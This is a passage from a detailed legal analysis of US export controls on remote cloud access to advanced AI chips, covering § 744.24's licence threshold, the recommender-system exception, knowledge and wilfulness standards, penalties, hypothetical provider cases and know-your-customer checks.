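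Section 744.24 makes it much harder than the May 2025 policy statement did for a provider to argue that it transferred nothing. The section specifies the change of use that requires a licence, and BIS identifies the operator as a party that may have to apply for one. The operator also knows more than the manufacturer did, because it signs contracts with the customers and can count the chips it assigns to them.

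A data centre can also cross the threshold gradually. If it rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company and the company later asks for 100 more, the second order takes the total above 12,000,000 TPP. An operator that checks only the size of each new order would miss this.

Data centres that already provided such services above the threshold before the rule's publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster traces the deadline to § 744.24(b)(3), under which they may otherwise "face future export restrictions". Applying within the 90 days is not enough, so an operator depends on how quickly BIS decides. The warning is unusual because it refers to the operator's future supplies, not a fine. A data centre that needs new Nvidia servers every year has much to lose from such a restriction even if BIS never brings a case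 against it.

The period does not help a data centre that takes on its first large Chinese customer after publication. It also does not cover new shipments. The rule's only allowance for shipments is a conditional 30-day one for some goods already on their way.

### The exception for recommender systems

A recommender system chooses what to show each user, such as the next video in an app or a list of products in an online shop. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) names online shops and social media companies as the main beneficiaries. BIS exempts these functions because it considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

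With this exception, the customer's purpose matters again. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Japan to rank products for its shoppers. The location of its headquarters and the number of chips both meet the terms of § 744.24, but the data centre needs no licence because of the exception. If the retailer uses the same chips to train a general language model, the data centre does need one. Since the retailer and the chips are the same in both cases, an investigator has to find out what the retailer ran on them.

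BIS need not show that the language model has a military purpose, so the inquiry is narrower than under § 744.22. It is also more technical, because investigators have to distinguish recommender work from model training and may need records of how the customer used the chips. A customer's description of its own business is not enough, because large internet companies do both. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos to users of its apps and also develops general AI models.

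Mixed use makes the threshold harder to apply. If the retailer assigns 1,500 chips to recommendations, which are exempt, and 500 to a language model, the result depends on which chips BIS counts. The rental stays below 12,000,000 TPP if BIS counts only the 500, but is well above it if BIS counts all 2,000. The retailer could also move chips between the tasks within minutes without changing its contract. A contract that limits the customer to recommender work would not reveal such a change, so an operator that relies on the exception needs another way to detect it.

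A chip manufacturer may ship servers under the exception after the data centre has shown it a credible plan for recommender work. If the customer later trains a model instead, the manufacturer did not know of that use when it shipped. But if the plan covers 2,000 of the most powerful chips for a small shop with few users, the manufacturer has good reason to doubt it.

### The older test for buying chips

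BIS had applied the headquarters test to physical supply for three years before it wrote § 744.24. BIS introduced that requirement in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and it took effect on 17 November 2023. A later version of the regulation, covering less powerful chips, gives an example of a company that meets the test: a cloud or server provider headquartered in China with its machines elsewhere.

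For chips made abroad, the BIS requirement applies when any party to the transaction is a company that meets the headquarters test, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a Wiley alert on the 2023 rules. Parties include the purchaser, the end user and any intermediate consignee (a company that receives the goods on their way to someone else). A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by ordering servers from Taiwan and having them delivered to a Japanese partner.

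In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips from § 744.23 to § 742.6, where it became part of a new worldwide licence requirement. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement had also stopped applying, at least for countries to which shipments had previously needed no licence.

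On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, classed BIS's announcement of non-enforcement as a "rule" that could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). This added to the uncertainty, but Rosenbaum and Levitt expected little practical effect because the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

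BIS answered the exporters on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the headquarters requirement remained in force everywhere outside the United States, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter that sold H100s to a Chinese company's Tokyo office in early 2026 could not cite the May 2025 announcement as a defense.

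The older test has no threshold, unlike § 744.24. A seller needs a licence to deliver even one H100 to a Chinese company's office in Tokyo, unless a licence exception applies. A Japanese-owned data centre in the same city can let that company use 750 H100s remotely without a licence under § 744.24. BIS described its aim in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as "further aligning" the protections on remote access with the controls on shipments, but the two still differ widely for a customer of moderate size.

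### Whether earlier rentals needed a licence

Chinese companies had rented large numbers of advanced chips abroad before November 2026. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule's assertions about whether those rentals were legal can be disputed. If Wiley is right that the earlier controls did not bar remote access, ordinary rentals were lawful.

The wording of the older test gives BIS some support. The preamble states that a licence is already required to supply advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau, and the word "for" could cover more than a sale. The fund manager, for example, signed up Chinese customers before buying servers for a Malaysian data centre. If the manager had bought particular servers to meet a Chinese customer's order, and only that customer was going to use them, BIS could argue that they were bought for a Chinese company, regardless of who owned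 them or where they were.

The cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014, on which Wiley relies, support the opposite reading. The definition of an end user also creates a difficulty for BIS, because the EAR define one as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a remote customer uses the chips without receiving them. The regulation's example of a company that meets the headquarters test is a Chinese cloud provider, which would own or hold the machines, rather than a Chinese customer of another company's cloud.

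The threshold in § 744.24 is perhaps the best argument against reading the older test to cover remote customers. The older test applies to a single chip and has no exception for recommender systems. If it had always covered remote customers, a Malaysian data centre would have needed a licence to rent one H100 to a Chinese shop, and BIS would have had little reason to add a requirement that begins at 758 H100s. It would have had equally little reason to put a purpose condition in the May 2025 policy statement.

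These arguments are strongest for a shared cloud, where the provider assigns machines from its own large pool to whichever customer needs them, and weakest where a supplier bought servers to a Chinese company's order and gave it exclusive control of them for most of their useful life. Such a customer has nearly everything a buyer would have except legal title, and BIS could reasonably say that the lease disguised a sale. A company charged over an ordinary rental could also argue that it had no fair warning, because BIS still had the old cloud opinions on its website in May 2026.

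BIS staff may not have drafted the assertions. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule is still just as binding, but its origin might help explain why its account of the past fits poorly with the agency's own opinions.

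The dispute affects data centres that still hold the chips as well as the companies that shipped them. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to use, store or service an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. If the original supply was unlawful, a data centre that learns of this may commit a new violation just by keeping the servers running.

The May 2026 guidance gives limited protection against this danger. BIS wrote that, until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. But the protection covers only operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR, which is the point in dispute. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The guidance does not excuse earlier shipments, and it refers companies that want to report their own violations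 to the usual procedure.

An operator with a large Chinese customer must therefore decide before 17 February 2027 whether to apply for a licence. To obtain one, it will probably have to tell BIS who the customer is and how many chips it uses, and BIS may ask when the service began. If BIS regards the earlier service as a violation, the application could become evidence against the operator or its supplier. If the operator does not apply, it has to end the service, reduce it below the threshold or risk losing access to new chips.

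## Establishing what a provider or user knew or intended

BIS can penalise some export violations without proving knowledge. For others, including those under §§ 744.22 and 744.24, it has to prove that the supplier had knowledge. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to prove that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. The same evidence may therefore be enough for one charge but not for another.

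### What the definition of knowledge covers

BIS defines knowledge in § 772.1 of the EAR for all its rules except those on foreign boycotts. The simplest form is positive knowledge that a circumstance exists. A data centre operator that has signed a contract with a company in Shenzhen, for example, has positive knowledge of where its customer is based. The definition also covers positive knowledge that something is "substantially certain to occur". This matters because a prohibited use usually happens after the supplier ships its goods. A manufacturer may be substantially certain that a customer will train a missile-design model in a data centre that is still empty.

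A supplier without this certainty still has knowledge if it has "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur. The definition gives no percentage. In 2004, BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", which would have set the threshold at just over 50 percent. The proposal would also have judged knowledge by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts. The current definition keeps the old wording.

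Under the last part of the definition, BIS may infer this awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts. A provider shows conscious disregard if it sees warning signs and carries on, and willful avoidance if it takes care not to see them. Both are evidence of awareness and do not replace it, so a provider that was merely careless and never thought about the matter did not have knowledge.

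BIS lists "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge" with the same meaning, so the phrase does not appear to create a separate test of what a sensible company would have noticed. The 2004 proposal would also have had little purpose if the EAR already used a reasonable-person test. In practice, the knowledge test and a reasonable-person test often give the same result, because investigators have to infer what a person knew. They ask what the person saw and whether anyone who saw it could have failed to draw the conclusion.

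According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the "high probability" wording has been in the EAR since 1996, and the American law against foreign bribery has had a similar standard since 1988. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025) cites a Senate report of December 2024 that criticised BIS for never having brought "significant penalties" on this basis. BIS had by then begun to emphasise the wording, in guidance in July 2024 and in an enforcement action the following month, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*.

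In July 2025, a company that sells chip-design software agreed to pay $140 million over exports to China. According to *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025), BIS's part of the settlement depended not only on the exporter's actual knowledge but also on what it had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability. The case shows that BIS will now use the full definition of knowledge for a large penalty. Because the company settled, no judge had to decide how strong the warning signs must be.

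### Strict liability, wilful blindness and wilfulness

In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Commerce Department could impose civil sanctions for export violations under strict liability, which requires no proof of knowledge or fault. That case arose under an earlier statute, but the wording of the present one, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, supports the same result. Its criminal provision applies to a person who "willfully" commits a violation, while its civil penalty provision refers only to "each violation".

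Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether the design infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law and held that a defendant must both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

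The EAR's knowledge standard is easier to meet than the test in *Global-Tech*, because avoiding the facts is only one way of proving awareness. Suppose a provider's manager writes in an email that the client is "almost certainly" a front for military intelligence, and then signs the contract. The manager did not avoid learning anything, so the *Global-Tech* test is not met. Under § 772.1, however, the email is direct evidence that the manager was aware of a high probability, so BIS does not need to infer that awareness.

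Proving wilfulness requires showing what a defendant knew about the law as well as the facts. The leading case is *Bryan v. United States* (1998), in which a man without a federal dealer's licence had other people buy pistols for him and resold them on street corners. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement. His promise to file off the serial numbers helped to show that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

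Courts have applied this reasoning to international trade. In *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), which concerned consulting services connected with Iran, the Ninth Circuit required proof that the accused knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew of the specific licensing rule. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), a professor had given foreign graduate students access to military drone research. The Sixth Circuit similarly did not require prosecutors to show that he knew the research was on the government's list of controlled military items. Both cases arose under other statutes, but the Export Control Reform Act uses the same word, "willfully".

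Wilfulness would be particularly hard to prove for ordinary rentals before November 2026. A provider that had read BIS's letters of 2009 and 2014 could honestly have believed that selling computing time was lawful, even to a Chinese company. If BIS is right that some of those rentals needed a licence, the provider might still face a civil penalty. But a jury would have good reason to acquit it of criminal charges unless other evidence, such as a lawyer's warning or forged customer records, showed that the provider believed it was breaking the law.

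### Matching the standard to the violation

BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, part 764 of the EAR, lists the violations. The state of mind that BIS must prove differs among them:

| Violation | State of mind to prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping without a licence that the destination requires, § 764.2(a) | None | Sending H100s to a Malaysian-owned data centre after November 2026 |
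| Breaching a control based on knowledge, such as § 744.22 or § 744.24, also under § 764.2(a) | Knowledge of the facts that trigger the licence requirement | Supplying a Japanese data centre that will rent 2,000 H100s to a Beijing company to train a language model |
| Causing, aiding or abetting a violation, § 764.2(b) | None stated in the text | Giving a shipper a false account of who will receive the chips |
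| Acting with knowledge of a violation, § 764.2(e) | Knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended | Running servers after learning that smugglers supplied them |
| Evasion, § 764.2(h) | Intent to evade the rules | Presenting one Chinese customer as five unrelated ones to hide its total use |
| Any of these as a crime | Wilfulness, proved beyond reasonable doubt | Doing so after a lawyer has warned that it is illegal |

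Knowledge can still matter in a civil case after *Iran Air*, as the first two rows show. Malaysia is now a controlled destination for advanced chips, so a supplier that ships them there without a required licence commits a violation whatever it knew. Japan is not a controlled destination, and a shipment to a data centre there needs a licence under § 744.24 only if the supplier knows about the large Chinese customer. Without that knowledge no licence is required, so there is no violation for which the supplier could be strictly liable.

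Strict liability still has a role in the Japanese case, because BIS has to prove that the supplier knew the facts about its customer but not that it knew the rule. A supplier that knows all the relevant facts is therefore liable for a civil penalty even if it has never heard of § 744.24.

Section 764.2(e) is different because it refers to knowledge of a "violation". Like General Prohibition Ten, it applies to people who deal with unlawfully supplied items. A data centre operator that knows only that its servers came through a small trading firm in Singapore does not know of a violation. If it learns that the firm lied to the manufacturer to avoid a licence requirement, it probably does know of one. The charge therefore requires some awareness that the law has been broken, which brings it close to wilfulness. But awareness of a high probability of a violation is enough, and BIS has to show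 only that its account is more likely than not to be true.

Section 764.2(b), which prohibits aiding and abetting a violation, does not specify a state of mind, although in ordinary legal usage aiding a violation implies intending to help it. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS warned that a cloud provider might have aided and abetted a violation when a customer exported a trained model. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that providers were to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and to apply for a licence if one was required. BIS has since rescinded that rule, but § 764.2(b) remains in force.

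### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* gives the fixed sum as $374,474. That figure dates from 2025 and still applies because the government made no adjustment for 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that a federal shutdown had prevented the government from publishing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation.

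For advanced chips, the alternative maximum penalty, which is based on the transaction's value, matters far more. A single unlawful shipment of 300 servers at $250,000 each is worth $75 million, so the maximum penalty is twice that, or $150 million. For a service that breaches § 744.6, the natural measure of value would be the rental price, which may be much lower.

The statute punishes a criminal violation with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A general federal law on fines can raise the maximum fine to twice the gain from the offence. BIS may also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in items covered by the EAR. A cloud provider under such an order could no longer lawfully obtain new American chips, which might harm it more than a fine.

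Knowledge affects the size of a penalty even where liability is strict. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* lists wilfulness, recklessness and management's awareness of the conduct as aggravating factors. Voluntary disclosure reduces the penalty, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation increases it. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that penalties are rising and that pending legislation could raise fines further.

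### Whose knowledge counts, and when

A company knows things only through its people, but neither the definition of knowledge nor § 764.2 explains when a company knows something or whether BIS may attribute every employee's knowledge to it. Export Law Blog discussed this problem when BIS charged a manufacturer, Amplifier Research, with acting with knowledge of its own illegal exports.

American courts fill the gap with general rules of company law, which usually attribute to a company what its employees learn within the scope of their jobs. If a customer tells a data centre's salesperson what its model is for, the company counts as knowing, even if the salesperson tells nobody else. The company probably would not count as knowing if a cleaner overheard the conversation, because dealing with customers is not part of a cleaner's job. Knowledge does not pass automatically between a parent and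 a subsidiary, so BIS would look for reports between the two, shared managers or joint approval of the deal.

Knowledge is harder to prove when no single person at a company knows enough. At a large data centre, an account manager may know that a customer has a Chinese parent, while a capacity planner sees only that account 4471 uses 1,000 H100s. Section 744.24 requires knowledge of both facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, so that a bank could not escape liability by dividing up its information. The D.C. Circuit rejected that approach in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, because the approach could make a company liable for fraud even if no employee had a guilty mind.

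Neither case concerned export controls. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning seems to fit the EAR better, because it is hard to show that either of two people was aware of a high probability of a prohibited use when each held only half of the evidence. But that reasoning helps only a company that divided its information for ordinary reasons. If managers kept customer names from the planners so that nobody would add up the chips, BIS could treat the arrangement as wilful avoidance.

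Under the EAR, BIS credits a voluntary disclosure only if it was made with the "full knowledge and authorization" of senior management. An engineer's report to BIS without that authorization therefore does not lower the company's penalty, although the engineer's knowledge may help to prove the violation.

A manufacturer must have known of the prohibited use when it shipped, but a provider charged under § 744.6 may have learned of it at any point during the rental. Under § 764.2(e), each later sale, repair or use counts separately. Investigators may still use later evidence to prove earlier knowledge. For example, a manager's message in June that "we always knew who this was for" is evidence of what the company knew when it shipped in January.

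### Letters and published guidance

Once BIS has sent a company an is-informed letter, the company needs a licence for the exports the letter covers, whatever it knows about its customers. In August 2022, before the first chip rules, BIS notified Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. If Nvidia had shipped the chips without a licence, BIS would not have had to prove that Nvidia knew what any buyer planned to do with them. The letter would also have been strong evidence that the violation was wilful.

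The letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS notified AMD separately. If Nvidia had forwarded its letter to a distributor, the distributor would not have been bound by it but would have learned that BIS saw a serious risk. A company that never receives a letter must still comply with any control that its own knowledge triggers.

BIS also sends weaker letters, which warn a company about a particular customer or address without imposing a licence requirement. Such a letter gives the company knowledge only through the information it contains. If it states that a named customer passed earlier purchases to a missile programme, it shows the company that a prohibited use of the next order is highly probable, unless the company finds a convincing explanation.

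Private warnings raise the same issue but carry less authority. GW Thompson Law, a law practice, criticised a BIS charge that relied on an outside tip-off, because BIS had not addressed in its charging letter whether the exporter had read the tip-off. An unread email shows at most that the company could have known. To prove knowledge, BIS would need evidence that someone opened the email, or that the company left it unopened for fear of what it contained.

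Published guidance goes to everyone at once, and some of it explains the law. The May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test responded to confusion in the industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An exporter that shipped to a Chinese subsidiary in April 2026 could therefore argue that it made an honest mistake. This would not prevent a civil penalty but would help against a charge of wilfulness. The argument is much weaker for a shipment that July, after the guidance came out.

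BIS has also used guidance to assert facts. In May 2025, it announced that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been made in breach of the EAR, and that anyone who used them risked violating General Prohibition Ten. BIS meant the announcement to put companies worldwide on notice about a whole class of products.

One can object that an agency cannot give people knowledge just by posting a document on its website. Section 772.1 requires awareness, and it refers to disregarding facts "known to a person". The operator of a small data centre in Indonesia may never have visited the BIS website, and CSIS notes that government training and outreach have slowed. Publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, gives everyone it affects legal notice of the rule, but not of facts about a customer. If BIS could create factual knowledge by publishing a general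 warning, it could turn any knowledge-based control into strict liability without changing the regulation.

BIS can reply that it uses guidance as evidence and does not claim that everyone has read it. A large cloud company with an export lawyer almost certainly receives each new notice, and its records may show that it circulated them. If the company deliberately stopped reading them, that would be wilful avoidance. This reply works well against specialists but poorly against the data centre in Indonesia.

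Reading a notice gives a company knowledge only of what the notice contains. The Huawei guidance identified particular chips, so a buyer could tell whether the warning applied to its purchase. The May 2025 policy statement on training identifies no customers, so it cannot by itself show what a provider knew about a particular customer.

### One rental, four providers

In a hypothetical case, a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen wants to rent 600 H100s in Japan for four months to train a model that sorts satellite images for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The chips have an aggregate TPP of about 9.5 million, below the threshold in § 744.24, so whether a licence is needed depends on the model's purpose. The company approaches four American cloud providers with data centres in Japan. All four are subject to § 744.6 as US persons, and each accepts the order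 without a licence.

The customer's project manager wrote to a sales engineer at the first provider that the Intelligence Bureau would receive the model. The engineer therefore had positive knowledge of a use that was substantially certain to occur, and courts would probably attribute this knowledge to the provider because the engineer learned it while handling the order. BIS has a strong civil case, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at the provider knew the rental was unlawful. A jury could infer that knowledge if, for example, the engineer forwarded the message to the compliance office and a manager replied, "Take that out of the file."

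The second provider's bank reported that the customer's parent company had contracts with Chinese military intelligence, and a technician reported that the customer's test files were labelled images of foreign naval bases. A manager read both reports and approved the rental. The bank's report alone could have an innocent explanation, because a military contractor can have civilian projects. Together with the images, it makes the prohibited purpose highly probable, and the manager's decision to go ahead is conscious disregard. The case would be weaker if the reports had gone to different offices and no one had read both.

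At the third provider, every new customer normally fills in a form about its owners and the purpose of the work. The salesperson told this customer to leave the form blank because "legal will only ask questions". This deliberate step to avoid the facts satisfies one half of the *Global-Tech* test, but BIS must still show why the salesperson took it. If the customer had hinted at government work in Beijing, the salesperson probably suspected the truth, and BIS could infer awareness of a high probability of prohibited use. If the salesperson merely wanted to close the deal before the end of the month, the provider was careless but may have had no knowledge.

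A provider that never asks customers about their purposes is harder to charge, because its failure to ask a particular customer doesn't show that it suspected that customer. For rentals above the threshold, BIS now describes due diligence as part of complying with § 744.24, so a provider that asks no questions has a poor excuse for its ignorance. But the licence requirement in that section still depends on knowledge.

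The fourth provider asked what the model was for, and the customer lied. The customer supplied sample images of rice fields, a letter from a real agricultural company, and a signed statement that the model would estimate crop yields. The provider checked these and found nothing wrong. It did not know of the military purpose and was not aware of a high probability of one, so it did not breach § 744.6, even though its chips trained the model. If a technician finds the naval images in the third month, continuing the service after that would be support with knowledge.

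Honest ignorance would not have protected the fourth provider under a rule that applies regardless of knowledge. If it had instead shipped servers to a Malaysian company without the licence required for that destination, having been convincingly deceived about their purpose would not be a defence to a civil charge, though it would be a reason for a lower penalty.

### The remote user

The customer in all four cases knew what the model was for. But most licence requirements apply to whoever exports, reexports or transfers an item, and § 744.6 applies to US persons. A Singapore company that only rents computing time does none of those things and is not a US person. BIS would therefore usually have to charge it with taking part in someone else's violation, unless it had taken control of the servers and passed them on, or was represented by an American employee whom § 744.6 covered personally.

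These charges can apply to foreigners. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2019) makes it unlawful for "a person" to conspire to violate the export rules or to cause a violation, and the EAR define a person to include foreign citizens and companies. If the first provider and its customer agreed to go ahead without a licence, both could face conspiracy charges. The customer could also have aided or induced the provider's violation by supplying the money and the instructions.

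A defence lawyer might cite *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), which concerned a British executive charged under the foreign-bribery law. That law lists the kinds of people it covers, and the Second Circuit held that prosecutors could not use conspiracy or aiding and abetting to reach a foreigner outside the list. Section 744.6 likewise names only US persons, so the customer could argue that BIS cannot extend it to a Singapore company by calling the company a conspirator. BIS has a good answer, because the statute bans any person from conspiring to commit or causing a violation. But no court appears to have settled the point for a cloud customer.

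Causing a violation is harder to prove against the fourth provider's customer. The provider believed the customer's lie, so it lacked knowledge and did not violate § 744.6. The customer can therefore argue that there was no violation for it to cause, and a more convincing lie would strengthen that defence. Prosecutors could try to avoid this result by using a general federal statute on people who wilfully cause others to do acts that would be crimes. They would argue that the customer had the guilty knowledge and the provider performed the act. A court would have to accept that one party's knowledge and another's service can together make up an offence under § 744.6.

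Sanctions cases offer limited support. In *United States v. Atilla* (2020), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a Turkish banker over a scheme that caused American banks to unknowingly process payments for Iran. Those services were prohibited whether or not the banks knew whom they were serving. The closest equivalent under the EAR is a customer that lies to get servers shipped to a controlled destination without the required licence. The customer has then caused a violation, because the supplier's shipment is prohibited regardless of what the supplier knew.

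The customer's lie may be a separate violation. Section 764.2(g) prohibits false statements made to the US government directly or "indirectly through any other person" for the purpose of an activity under the EAR. If the fourth provider includes the crop-yield story in a licence application or a report, BIS can charge the customer with misleading the agency. If the statement stays in the provider's files, the customer can argue that it misled only a private company. Anyone who makes a covered statement must tell BIS in writing when a material fact or intention changes. A retailer that truthfully described a recommender system in a licence application would have to report a later decision to train a language model on the same chips.

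Section 764.2(e) may reach the user more directly, because it forbids any person to "use" an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it. Suppose a Beijing developer rents 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan to train a language model, and the operator admits that it has no licence under § 744.24. The developer knows of the violation and keeps using the chips. It could object that, under BIS's cloud opinions, it received a service, not an item. But those opinions concerned whether an export had occurred, and someone who runs a program on a chip for months uses the chip in the ordinary sense of the word.

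To prove a criminal charge against the developer, prosecutors would need to show that it knew its conduct was unlawful. A rental contract may help them if it forbids uses that breach American export law and the developer discussed how to get around that restriction. A shell company created to hide the developer's name is weaker evidence, since the developer may have had commercial reasons for secrecy.

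A US court can try the developer's managers only if the United States can get custody of them, for example after they travel to a country that will extradite them. BIS can bring an administrative case without an arrest and issue a denial order, which would forbid others to supply the developer with items covered by the EAR. It can also place the developer on the Entity List without proving a violation.

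## Checking a cloud customer before and during a rental

A provider that checks its customers can refuse a prohibited rental before it begins. If a customer deceives the provider anyway, its records help show that it did not know about the prohibited use. BIS has published advice on such checks since the 1990s, but wrote most of it for companies that sell goods. A cloud provider has to adapt that advice to a service that may run for months and whose real user may be hidden behind several other companies.

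The oldest advice is in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an appendix to the EAR that contains "know your customer" guidance and a list of red flags, which are facts suggesting that a customer plans a prohibited use or resale. In one of BIS's examples, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. A seller must inquire if it sees a red flag, but otherwise it may generally rely on what the customer says without verifying it.

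BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on the same day as the policy statement on AI training, added eleven red flags for advanced chips and a list of checks. BIS wrote it for chip suppliers, whose customers include cloud providers. A cloud provider can run the same checks on its own customers, and may have to, because its supplier will want to know the results.

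### The customer and its owners

The first step is to identify the customer. BIS suggests collecting its name, address, website and line of business and, for a new customer, a copy of its business licence. It also recommends checking when the customer was founded, because a company founded after the chip controls began in October 2022 may exist to get around them. Other warning signs are a virtual office, an address close to that of a company on the Entity List, and a website whose English version differs from the original.

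BIS does not list documents that always suffice. Good evidence at this step is a company register entry, a bank account and a working office that all match the same business. Providers often go wrong by checking only whether a name appears on a list of restricted parties. The developer with the suitcases set up a company in Kuala Lumpur that had Malaysian directors and, as far as anyone has reported, was on no such list. But it was brand new, and a new company that wants hundreds of AI servers should prompt questions.

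The provider then has to trace the customer's ownership to the ultimate parent, because the headquarters test depends on where that parent is based. BIS considers it a red flag if a supplier cannot determine the parent's location or the customer refuses to disclose it. Holland & Knight (2026) advises suppliers to examine the corporate structure of end users as well as customers. A sound file would contain a register extract for each company in the chain, up to one that no other company controls, and evidence of where that last company has its headquarters.

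Tracing a customer's ownership usually fails at an offshore holding company. A certificate from an offshore register may prove that the company exists without showing who owns it. The provider then needs the shareholder list from the customer, or confirmation from an auditor who has seen the list.

A customer's ownership also matters if a company on the Entity List holds a stake in it. In September 2025, BIS issued its "Affiliates Rule", which extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed companies. Kharon, which sells data on corporate ownership, explains that the stakes of several listed owners are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another would have met the 50% threshold. BIS also added a red flag under which a supplier that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out the size of the stake or, if that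 is impossible, get any licence that the owner's listing would require.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, according to the law firm blog Cleary Trade Watch, and extended the suspension in 2026. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains that during the first year BIS again treated an unlisted subsidiary as legally distinct from its listed parent but still expected exporters to look for red flags. A search for the subsidiary's name will not reveal its connection to the parent, because the government's combined screening list omits unlisted companies that listed ones own, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions*.

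### Resellers and the users behind them

A reseller can pass every check on its own identity and ownership while renting the chips for someone else. Section 744.24 covers indirect access, so the provider also has to ask who will use the chips. BIS counts uncertainty about the ultimate user as a red flag, and it lists advanced chips among the items whose supplier would normally know who that is. BIS also considers it a red flag if a customer that sells cloud services "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not based in China.

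The best evidence is a list of the reseller's users that shows where each is headquartered and how many chips it will use. BIS also recommends that customers promise in writing to comply with the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to their own customers. The usual mistake is to accept that promise in place of the list. The promise may help the provider sue the reseller later, but the provider still won't know who is using the chips. BIS has similarly recommended that banks, when dealing with exports to Russia, review their customers and, "where appropriate, customers' customers".

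Chip suppliers face the same problem earlier, when they sell to a data centre. BIS advises them to get a written statement that the data centre has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and to confirm this with a site visit or an independent auditor. A data centre that cannot run the servers may be a false address for chips going elsewhere.

BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of these servers, because they could supply many chips for training. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, not counting the power for cooling. That many chips is more than ten times the threshold that BIS later set in § 744.24. The 94 servers that fit within the threshold need about one megawatt, and the 300 servers in Malaysia would have needed about three if each held eight H100s.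 A supplier that looks closely only at 10-megawatt sites could therefore miss rentals far above the threshold.

### The intended use

The provider needs to know the customer's purpose because the controls on weapons and military intelligence apply to rentals of any size, and because the exception for recommender systems depends on what the chips are used for. BIS recommends that suppliers ask for a signed certificate that names the end user, describes the intended use and rules out weapons and military-intelligence work.

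A certificate is useful only if the provider can compare it with the order. A stated use of "AI research" is too vague because it fits almost any order. If a customer writes that it will train a speech-recognition model for hospitals on 400 chips for ten weeks, the provider can ask whether the customer works with hospitals and whether the model needs that many chips. The most common mistake is to file the certificate without asking such questions. The provider can later use technical monitoring to check the stated use, but only if the customer described it specifically.

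Most of the red flags in BIS's supplement, such as an abnormal shipping route or a freight company named as the final destination, concern goods. In January 2026, only one, the AI Diffusion Rule's warning about exported weights, dealt directly with renting computing power to train a model. BIS has since rescinded that rule.

### Resolving a red flag and keeping the file

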